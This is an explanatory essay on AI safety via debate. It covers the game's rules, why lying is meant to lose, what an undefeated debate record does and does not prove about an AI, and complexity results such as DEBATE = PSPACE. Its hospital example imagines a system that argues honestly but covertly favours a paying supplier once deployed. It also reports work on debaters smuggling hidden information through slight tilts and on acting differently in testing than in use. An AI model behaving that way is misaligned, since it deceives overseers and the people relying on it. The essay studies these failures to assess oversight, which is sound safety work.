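# AI safety via debate: what beating every rival shows about an AI

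## What is AI debate, and what would its winner have to prove?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question, a judge (usually a person) reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developers use the verdict to train the systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Researchers still work on it, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches to the problem it addresses.

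If an AI won all of its debates, against every rival that anyone could put up, people might trust it in different ways. They might believe its answers, believe that it argued in good faith, or be willing to give it a job with no judge present. Evidence that supports one of these kinds of trust may not support another.

### Work that people cannot check

Developers steer AI systems largely through human feedback, which works better for some tasks than others. A person can label a photograph or pick up a block with a robot gripper, so a system can learn these tasks by copying. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but most people can recognise a good one, so they can score the attempts and the system can learn to earn high scores. Irving and colleagues worried about tasks where the behaviour is too complicated for people to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle for them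 to notice. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short web summary of the paper, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the more recent example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. A person handed the finished study might have to redo much of it to know whether to believe it.

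If the judge approves answers that only look right, training rewards the AI for producing them. Researchers who work on scalable oversight try to prevent this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answer. But those flaws may not be real, and the judge may be no better at spotting that, so another critic has to check the criticism, and so on. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled that this regress had long struck him as "ridiculous epicycles". AlphaGo, a program that reached very strong play at the board game Go, changed his mind. If each critic's job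 is to defeat the one before, the whole series amounts to a two-player game, and machine learning had just turned out to be very good at those.

### The rules

In its simplest form the game of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
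4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Several details set this apart from a courtroom or a school debating contest. Nobody assigns the sides, so each debater can choose whichever answer it expects to be able to defend. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard to settle, though it then has to defend that answer like any other. And it needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. A debater that makes ten claims, one of them false, can lose on the false one, which keeps debates short because the rival goes straight for the weakest claim. (This is awkward when a case rests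 on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a rival can attack a weak point only for being overstated.)

Debate relies on each side having a reason to expose the other, and the zero-sum rule provides one. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent pair of lies.

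In training, both debaters can be copies of one model. The model debates itself many times, and a learning algorithm adjusts it towards the arguments that won. Human verdicts are expensive, so the developers would train a separate model to predict them and use it to judge most of the debates.

### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, but a judge who hears only that cannot tell whether a better answer exists. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks.

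The debate ends when a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's confidence does not end it, because the judge's opinion has swung with nearly every statement, and the judge may have felt sure each time.

The debate left out much that a human adviser would cover, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is currently February, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. We can picture the full set of considerations as a tree in which every statement branches into all the possible replies, and every reply branches again. The true reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too big to show to anyone, and the debate follows a single path through it.

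That path can stand in for the tree because each debater chose the moves most likely to win. Bob could have raised any objection to Alaska. If Alice can answer his best one, the others would have done no better, and the judge doesn't need to hear them. The same reasoning applies to the replies Alice didn't choose. Similarly, the best opening move in Go depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is some evidence about which move is best.

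The rule against changing one's answer follows from this. Suppose Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, even though Hawaii may be the better destination, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. In training, this rule teaches the debater to open with the answer that will survive, though it would be an odd way to treat a person who has just learned something. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough, because any opening other than the best destination loses to a better suggestion.

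All of this depends on how well Bob argues. If he has never heard of express passports, Alice wins with Alaska and the judge learns nothing about whether Bali was possible. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if we assume the opponent played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

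### Why lying is supposed to lose

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on what they call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" for a debater.

Another of their examples shows why someone might believe this. The debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle in the photograph is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, cannot admit this and says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits both the picture and the previous lie, while Alice chooses which detail to challenge. In the end they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal.

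The example favours honesty because the dispute can always shrink to something the judge can look at. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They support the claim with a theorem about idealised judges and a small experiment with handwritten digits.

If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope that three further things follow. One is that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only its own, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They reason that a liar facing a competent opponent loses and would do better to switch to telling the truth. But even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater far more able than its opponent might still lie successfully. Irving and colleagues grant this, and it is one reason they want evenly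 matched debaters.

Irving and colleagues also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. This could fail if both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. One could then go back to lying and win for a while. Success at Go and similar games is encouraging, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge. The gap remains, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any work on scalable oversight.

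The remaining hope is that debaters trained this way will be about as capable as an AI trained without safety measures. If they are weaker, developers will be tempted to skip the debate. The paper concedes that arguing well for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it.

### What people might use a debate for

Irving and colleagues designed debate to provide a training signal. They describe alignment, bringing an AI's behaviour into line with what people want, as "a training-time problem", because a system's incentives are hard to repair after training. Once trained, their debater can state its answer without a debate. On this view, according to Barnes, someone who ran just one debate would have no particular reason to believe the answer. The hope is that a model trained for a long time to win debates ends up giving correct answers.

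A person might also hold a debate to settle one question before making a decision. Irving described several ways to do this with trained debaters. The person can trust the opening answer, have the system play a thousand debates using its own prediction of the judge's verdicts and see which answer holds up, or judge a few debates themselves to learn what the issues are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this use from training and notes that the person often faces only one model. This is structured like consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions with no opponent. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy.

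Debate can also be a contest for choosing which AI to trust, in which someone pits different systems against each other, keeps score and uses the winner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent time at OpenAI, describes something close to this in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He says that he cannot tell whether to believe a physicist's stories about Euclidean wormholes, but does a little better when several physicists argue in front of him. By analogy, a person could have AIs try to refute each other and judge which is giving the better advice. The 2018 paper similarly remarks that an amateur Go player can estimate which of two professionals is stronger by watching them play one game, without being able to evaluate the moves.

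The amateur learns which player is better at Go. A debating contest likewise measures skill at debating, so anyone who wants to trust the champion with other work needs some reason to think that this skill and trustworthiness go together. The training proposal does not directly provide that reason, because in self-play the winner and the loser are the same model, so there is no champion to pick. The idea of an undefeated AI, one that has beaten every other AI in some stated pool, applies to the contest rather than to the training proposal.

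### True, honest or friendly

The least we could conclude from a win is that the winning answer is true. That answer is about Alaska and Bali, so its truth implies nothing about the debater's character.

A stronger conclusion is that the debater argued honestly. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful one as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, and adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model believes. For debate, it makes sense to require that an honest debater both say only what it believes and not try to mislead the judge, since a careful selection of true statements can be very misleading.

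A debater can make an honest argument that is wrong, or a dishonest argument for the right answer. If Alice has never heard of the express passport service, its objection to Bali is honest but wrong. If Alice knows about the service and raises the passport problem anyway, betting that Bob doesn't know, the argument is dishonest even if Alaska is the best place to go.

The strongest conclusion is that the AI is friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "friendly AI" for very powerful systems that reliably act on human values. Here, it means an AI whose aims and conduct are good for people both in and outside debates. Honesty in debate is a much weaker property. An AI could, for example, give accurate travel advice because that is the quickest way to get its customers' bank details.

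A debater can also pursue an aim of its own in a debate that ends with the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) starts from the observation that there is usually more than one way to argue for a correct verdict. The debater still chooses which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and tilts each one by an amount too small to make it lose the debate. The tilts carry information about a separate matter that the judge never asked about, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if every report is accurate to within the permitted margin.

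Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish outer alignment, which holds when training rewards what the programmers want, from inner alignment, which holds when the trained system pursues what training rewarded. In their toy example, an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may then navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

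Debate rewards a system for winning. Whether winning requires true answers and honest arguments is a question of outer alignment, and the central claim is a proposed answer. Even if winning does require them, the trained system might care about telling people the truth, about winning, or about something else for which winning was useful. As long as these aims lead to the same statements, no one can tell from the verdicts which aim the system has. Irving raised this problem himself in the 2019 interview, saying that a debater that became very good at the task might end up "having separate goals" and that it was "certainly not clearly aligned because the goal is to win the game".

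Irving and colleagues never claimed that winning debates makes an AI friendly. OpenAI described debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, and said that making those goals robust would take additional techniques. The paper warns that the training process could be unsafe even if the equilibrium it leads to is aligned. Irving told an interviewer that if telling the truth is the best way to play, and the system plays well, the result is a value-aligned system, but he immediately called these "large assumptions". When asked how the alignment would carry over once someone took the agent out of the debate game, he answered, "You don't. We don't take it out of the context."

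## What follows from the bare fact that an AI beats every rival?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to place its drug orders. It holds a contest in which each pair of ten systems debates 50 questions about medicines in front of a panel of doctors. One system, A, wins all 450 of its debates, and the hospital has to decide whether to use A.

### The premise written out

Let R be the pool of rivals, Q the set of questions and J the judge (here, the panel). The result is then:

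*For every rival B in R and every question q in Q, J prefers A to B in their debate on q.*

Of the systems in the contest, A is the most convincing to J on Q. This doesn't directly show whether A's answers are true, or whether A is honest or friendly. A may not even remain the most convincing if the hospital changes the rivals, the questions or the judge.

A debater's rank can depend heavily on how the debates are judged. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models in two ways, after debates about British politics. For one ranking, crowdworkers read pairs of short excerpts and picked the more persuasive speaker. The other used formal rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing its own. The crowdworkers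 ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. Under the formal rules, a student the crowdworkers had ranked 15th came first, and their favourite, a version of GPT-4o, came 13th.

The formal ranking is rough, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. Each language model decided whether it had conceded, so a model could avoid losing by never conceding, and many pairs of models never debated each other. But the method of judging affected the ranking much more than the judges' politics did. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning crowdworkers produced similar rankings.

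Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define winning and truth separately in their mathematical model of debate. One function turns the finished dialogue, plus one fact that the judge checks, into a score for each debater. Another measures how far the winning answer is from the truth. The definition of a debate doesn't connect the two functions, so showing that the winning answer will be true requires a proof for particular rules, questions and judges. The proof would also assume optimal play, and A may be far from optimal if the other nine systems are weak.

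### Two systems with the same record

Suppose that A is friendly, and that a second system, A*, makes the same statements A would make in every debate but acts differently once it has the job. It might favour a supplier that pays its developer, and hide the extra cost. Someone could build A* without much ingenuity by adding a rule to A that passes every request other than a debate to a different program.

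If the hospital enters A* in place of A, and the rivals know nothing about their opponent except what it says, they face the same arguments and give the same replies. The doctors then read the same transcripts, so A* wins the same 450 debates.

Any rule that sorts AIs into friendly and unfriendly using only their wins and losses must classify A and A* the same way, because their records are identical, so it gets one of them wrong. A rule that uses the full transcripts has the same problem, because those match too. If the systems choose their words partly at random, A and A* are equally likely to produce any given transcript, so the rule still has no way to distinguish them.

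This argument is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem about debate. The closest published result concerns behavioural tests in general. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an evaluator who observes an AI in a limited set of situations. If two hypotheses about the AI's aims predict the same behaviour in all of those situations but different behaviour elsewhere, they give every possible set of test results the same probability. No method that uses only the results can then tell which hypothesis is right, however many tests of the same kind are run.

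Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. One imagined agent avoids lava everywhere, while another avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Both pass every test, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time.

The theorem assumes that a pair of hypotheses like this exists, so it gives no estimate of how common systems like A* are. Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how differently an AI can behave in testing and in use. The limit depends on how much the AI's input reveals about which of the two it is in, and if the input reveals nothing, the behaviour cannot differ at all. This does not help the hospital much, because a debate has an opponent and a judge and a drug order has neither, so a system could easily tell them apart.

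The theorem and the argument about debate both cover fragile systems as well as scheming ones, so they don't rely on examples like A*, which may seem contrived, especially in the version with the bribes. A system that argues very well about dosage but places orders carelessly has the same debate record as one that does both well. The hospital might reasonably think such carelessness more likely than a plot.

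### Can anything beat every rival?

The hospital could not expose A* by adding it to the pool, because A and A* would tie. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a contest between two agents v and w by a function φ, which can be the probability that v beats w, minus one half. If the game treats both players alike, swapping them reverses the sign:

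φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

No AI can beat every possible AI, because one of them is a copy of itself. When v and w are the same agent, φ must equal its own negative, so φ is zero and each copy wins half the time. "A beats every rival" must therefore mean either that A beats every member of a stated pool that contains no equal of A, or that A beats or ties every rival.

This assumes a fair format, but Irving and colleagues noted that speaking first or second could bring an advantage in the basic debate game. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a significant bias towards the second speaker when language models debated in turns. If A always spoke second, the hospital should attribute some of A's wins to the speaking order. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, or holding each debate twice with the order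 reversed.

Luck matters too. A system with a 99% chance of winning each debate, independently of the others, has only about a 1% chance of winning all 450. So a contest may well have a clear best debater that loses at least once. The hospital would probably settle for a system that wins most of its debates against each rival.

Even then there may be no undefeated system, because majority preferences can be circular. Suppose the panel has three doctors and decides by majority. The first ranks the systems A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three doctors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each doctor is consistent, but every system loses to another. An option that beats each of the others in a majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and there isn't one here.

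A single judge can also have circular preferences. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models compare other models' answers two at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the preferences among three models ran in a circle on about 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on about 8% when all three were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced circles on more than 20% of instructions in both cases. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions and showed each pair in both orders, they found no circles among 20 models. The judges compared single answers rather than debates, but the pattern matters for the hospital's premise because circles are a much bigger problem for a requirement to win on every question than for a requirement to win on average.

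With three debaters and even odds in each match, the chance that one goes undefeated is 3/4. Of the eight equally likely sets of results, six contain an undefeated debater and two form a circle. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) gives the formula for uneven odds. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + ε. Each debater then has a (1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε) chance of beating both of the others. If the favourite wins each match 80% of the time, that chance is 16%, so just over half of such contests have no undefeated debater.

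With ten debaters and even odds in each debate, the chance that one of them beats all nine others is 10/2⁹, or about 2%. So an undefeated record in a pool of ten is good evidence that the winner is better than its rivals at something, but it doesn't show what that something is.

Larger pools can make an undefeated option rarer still. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies a panel of fixed size that ranks a growing number of AI responses. Each person's ranking is drawn from a random process that may favour some responses, within limits. As the number of responses grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others by majority falls towards zero. With three people, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that, depending on how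 people's preferences are spread, the chance can be as high as 1 or far lower than if everyone ranked the options completely at random.

Debating skill may be nothing like a random ranking. If one quantity, such as general ability, decided every match, the most able system would be the favourite against every other. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the kind they study splits into a part that works like this and a part made of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most games have both parts.

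The circular part also limits what a pool can show. Someone who had seen only rock and paper played would think paper unbeatable, because they would not know about scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about agents, noting that one that seems inferior may belong to a circle that nobody has yet seen in full. The hospital's ten systems may be missing the kind that beats A, so A's record is weak evidence about how it would do against an eleventh system that argues in a new way.

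When no single agent is best, a result from game theory is that a random mixture of agents can still do at least as well as any rival on average. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. The hospital could likewise choose among several systems at random, in proportions that no rival beats on average. But the mixture might include both friendly and unfriendly systems, so it would be odd to trust it with drug orders.

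### How much evidence a win provides

The identical-record argument shows that A's record cannot prove A friendly. It could still make friendliness more likely, in the way that a good reference makes a job applicant more likely to be competent. How much more likely depends on two numbers: the share f of entrants that are friendly, and the ratio r between a friendly entrant's chance of winning the contest and an unfriendly entrant's. By Bayes' rule,

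P(friendly, given a win) = fr / (fr + 1 − f)

A larger contest might have 100 entrants, 20 of them friendly. For simplicity, we can assume that only some entrants debate well enough to win, and that each of these is equally likely to win. The table shows three possibilities.

| How likely a friendly AI is to win, compared with an unfriendly one | Friendly AIs good enough to win | Unfriendly AIs good enough to win | Chance that the winner is friendly |
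|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as likely | 10 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 50% |
| Equally likely | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Half as likely | 2 of 20 | 16 of 80 | about 11% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that the winner can be no more likely to be friendly than an entrant drawn at random, or even less likely. Even in the favourable case, the winner has only a 50% chance of being friendly. For the hospital to be 95% confident, friendly AIs would have to be 76 times as likely to win as the others.

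Holding more debates does not necessarily help. Extra rounds eliminate the weaker debaters, friendly or not, until only those good enough to win remain. In the middle row of the table, 4 friendly and 16 unfriendly systems remain, and further wins would not change that proportion.

Being friendly may not help an AI win. An honest debater can say only what it believes, while a dishonest one with the same knowledge and skill can say the same things and can also lie. The extra options cannot hurt it if it chooses well. If lies do lose to refutation, as Irving and colleagues hope, an unfriendly AI that wants to win will argue honestly and do as well as a friendly one. So the better a debate works at making every AI tell the truth, the less we can learn from its result about which AIs would tell the truth without it.

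A friendly AI could still have an advantage if real systems don't choose perfectly, for instance if arguing insincerely makes them argue worse. Carro and colleagues looked for this effect. They first identified four language models' opinions on 145 contentious questions, mostly moral dilemmas, by repeating and rewording each question to check that the answers were stable. Then the models debated, with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion.

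That is some evidence that sincerity helps, but when another language model directly compared arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's opinion as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. When Carro and colleagues described the judge to the debaters and let them choose sides, the models also tended to pick the side the judge seemed likely to favour rather than the side they believed. The study compared sincere and insincere arguments by the same models, whereas the hospital needs to compare friendly and unfriendly systems. It gives no figure for r, and I would not assume r is much above 1.

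### The missing premises

The hospital could reach a stronger conclusion by adding premises to the bare result. Four would take it most of the way:

1. **A capable and willing rival:** at least one rival can find any serious flaw in A's case, and wants to point it out.
2. **A competent judge:** the judge recognises a sound objection, and rules against A if A cannot answer it.
3. **Relevant questions:** the debates are about how to act in the situations that the job will involve.
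4. **The same conduct outside:** once it has the job, A acts as it argued in the debates.

If A's rival is capable of finding flaws and willing to point them out, the hospital can conclude that any serious flaw in A's case came up during the debate. The zero-sum rule gives rivals a reason to object, and *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that departing from that rule in any way is risky when people use debate to check whether an AI's answers are safe. But a willing rival may still be unable to find a flaw, and some false arguments may be too complicated for either side to fault.

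If the judge is also competent, the hospital can conclude that A's case survived the best objections available, and can therefore give some credence to its answers on Q. Besides being sensible, the judge must have something to check the claims against. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

These answers are useful advice if the questions are relevant. Fifty debates about dosage, however well A argues, don't show what it would do if the cheapest supplier had a poor safety record. If the questions cover such cases, the hospital can conclude that A gives good advice about them. That may be enough if a pharmacist reads the advice and places the orders. But an AI can know the right thing to do, say so truthfully, and then do something else. This is an objection to a more ambitious view discussed in *Empirical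 Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. On that view, truthfulness is enough for alignment because people can ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is.

Only the premise about conduct outside the debate closes this gap, because A* meets the other three premises as well as A does, as long as the questions concern what an AI *should* do. With all four premises, the hospital can conclude that A will act well in the kinds of situations the questions covered. It still can't conclude that A is friendly in general, which would require good conduct in situations nobody thought to ask about.

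The hospital might ask A what it *will* do. If A* falsely promises to treat all suppliers equally, its case contains a flaw, and the first premise then requires a rival that can discover it. A rival that sees only the debate cannot. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate that gives each side tools for inspecting the other's internal workings and rewards it for presenting evidence of deception. The records of A and A* could then differ, provided that the tools work and the judge can understand what they reveal, though whether they can reveal an AI's aims is a separate problem.

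Buhl and colleagues divide the problem similarly in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their argument needs four claims: the AI has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. An undefeated record is mainly evidence for the first claim, but does not fully establish it, because the best of ten weak debaters may still be weak. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a guarantee about training, with evidence that the AI could not have earned substantially more reward by debating differently.

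## When is the true answer the winning answer?

Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on skill at debate making an AI mostly honest, which requires rules and a judge under which false answers lose. Researchers have proved that false answers lose in some idealised debates. The best known proof is in the 2018 paper, where Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and worked out which questions it could settle with the help of two debaters.

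### What a judge with little time can settle

The program, H, must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. H represents a judge who can't spend very long on any question, while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Working alone, H can answer the yes-or-no questions in the class computer scientists call P. One example is whether a given number is prime, meaning a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.

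With one adviser, H can also settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof that H can check. For example, H might be asked whether a 600-digit number has a divisor (other than 1) below some limit. H may have no hope of finding one, but can check one the adviser supplies with a single division. H doesn't need to trust the adviser, because if there is no such divisor, nothing the adviser offers will pass the check. The answer is yes if *there is* a proof x that H accepts.

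Now suppose there are two debaters. Alice argues for "yes" by stating x, Bob argues for "no" by replying with y, and H decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if *there is* an x such that, *for all* y, H rules for Alice. It says "there is" because Alice chooses x, and "for all" because Bob will choose whichever reply does Alice the most damage. A longer debate adds more of these alternating conditions:

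*there is x₁ such that for all x₂ there is x₃ such that … H rules for Alice*

Go has the same form. The first player can force a win if they have a move such that, for every reply, they have a further move, and so on until the game ends with them ahead. Even a beginner can count the final score.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this result DEBATE = PSPACE. The proof takes only two sentences because a textbook theorem already shows that every PSPACE question can take the alternating form above.

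The proof of the textbook theorem repeatedly cuts a long computation in half. A computation with little memory may run for 2ⁿ steps, but at any moment its state is short enough to write down. Alice gives the final result and the state halfway through. If the result is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks a half with an error. Alice then gives the state in the middle of that half, and Bob picks again. After n rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check.

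If one of the undefeated AI's rivals plays optimally and the judge is as reliable as H, then every answer the AI won with is true, because that rival would have beaten it on any false one.

### Six primes or seven

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting primes. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice must split that half the same way.

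| Range in dispute | Actual primes | Alice's number | How Alice divides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, and 3 in 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, and 2 in 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, and 1 in 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not |

Bob challenges the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but would still have ended up claiming that a non-prime number was prime. If Alice had answered six and split that count truthfully between the halves, Bob could have challenged any half without ever reaching a false claim.

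The judge has done a few additions and checked one number. For a range up to 2²⁰⁰, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10³⁰ steps, but the debate would need only 200 rounds.

The judge may not need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write out every step of the judge's reasoning, and Bob point to one step that is wrong. If the reasoning consists of a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the one Bob chose, then three more to check its two inputs and its output. They prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

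*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that the 2018 result requires Bob to work out which of Alice's claims is false, and that this could take far more computing than making the claims did.

### Worlds, answers and checks

Few of the questions that people ask come with a procedure for checking the answer. Kovařík and Carey wanted a model that would also cover questions such as which restaurant to visit. Theirs has four main ingredients:

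- **Worlds:** all the ways things might be, with a probability for each. The debaters know which world is the real one, and the judge does not.
- **Answers:** everything a debater may reply to the question.
- **Distance from the truth:** a number for each answer in each world, which is zero if the answer is exactly right. For restaurants, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be.
- **Experiments:** checks that the judge can make, such as comparing two menus.

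The debaters choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. The judge runs one experiment and scores the debaters, and the higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* if the outcome's distance from the truth is zero in every possible world, whichever Nash equilibrium the debaters play. If the distance is never more than ε, the debate is ε-truth-promoting.

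They then study a simple version called a feature debate, in which every argument reveals one fact, or feature, such as the brightness of one pixel in a picture. The question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1, which can be a probability. Each debater has N turns. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for all the worlds and updates them perfectly after each argument, reaching a final belief b. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first one's score is

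|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the other's is the negative of this. A debater therefore does well by answering close to what the judge will end up believing. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the features themselves, since the opponent could point one out and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

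### How a short debate misleads a perfect judge

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose a batch of medicine is safe only if all ten of its ingredients are pure, and the judge initially gives each ingredient an even chance. In fact they are all pure. With five turns, the honest debater can reveal five pure ingredients, while the opponent uses its turns to describe the colour of the packaging. The judge correctly calculates that the other five are all pure, and the batch therefore safe, with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so an answer of 3% beats the true answer of 100%.

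It would be better for the judge to conclude that the debate was too short, and the rules of Irving and colleagues let a debater argue for that conclusion. In a 100-move debate about who wins a game of Go, Alice could claim that the game will take too long to settle, and then play to prolong it. Her claim is correct if Bob can't win within 100 moves.

Other questions confuse the judge. Suppose the debaters are arguing about whether the number of switches turned on, out of ten, is odd or even. All ten are on, but the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being on, so the judge starts out 91% sure that the number is even. When a debater reveals that one switch is on, the judge becomes 92% sure that the number is odd, and after another, 93% sure that it is even. If the debate is too short to reveal every switch, the result depends on who speaks last. Irving and colleagues note that people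 running a debate can watch for this by asking the judge's opinion along the way. The debate isn't working if that opinion still swings with every statement at the end.

A debater can also stall. In the holiday example, the passport problem seemed to rule out Bali until Bob mentioned the express service. Kovařík and Carey build questions with many such problems, each of which has a solution. Whenever the dishonest debater reveals a problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops sharply, and the honest debater has to explain the solution to restore it. If each solution takes three facts to explain, one per turn, then answering five problems takes fifteen of the honest debater's turns.

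Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for bad debates by checking whether the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. A large difference means the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. This test would expose the argument about the switches but miss the medicine example, where the judge ends at 3% whoever goes first.

### When short debates do well

The true answer is more likely to win if the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Four facts favour "yes" and multiply the odds of "yes" by 8, 4, 2 and 2. Two facts favour "no" and each divide those odds by 4. With all six facts, the odds of "yes" are 8 to 1, or 89%. With two turns each, the debaters use their strongest facts and the judge ends at 2 to 1, or 67%.

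The best answer in this short debate is 67%, whoever speaks first. That is wrong, though on the correct side of 50%, and the error comes entirely from evidence that neither debater had time to use. The error would be larger if one side had many weak facts. Good debaters present their strongest facts first, so the judge can also stop early, once the losing debater couldn't catch up even if all its remaining facts were as strong as the last one it presented.

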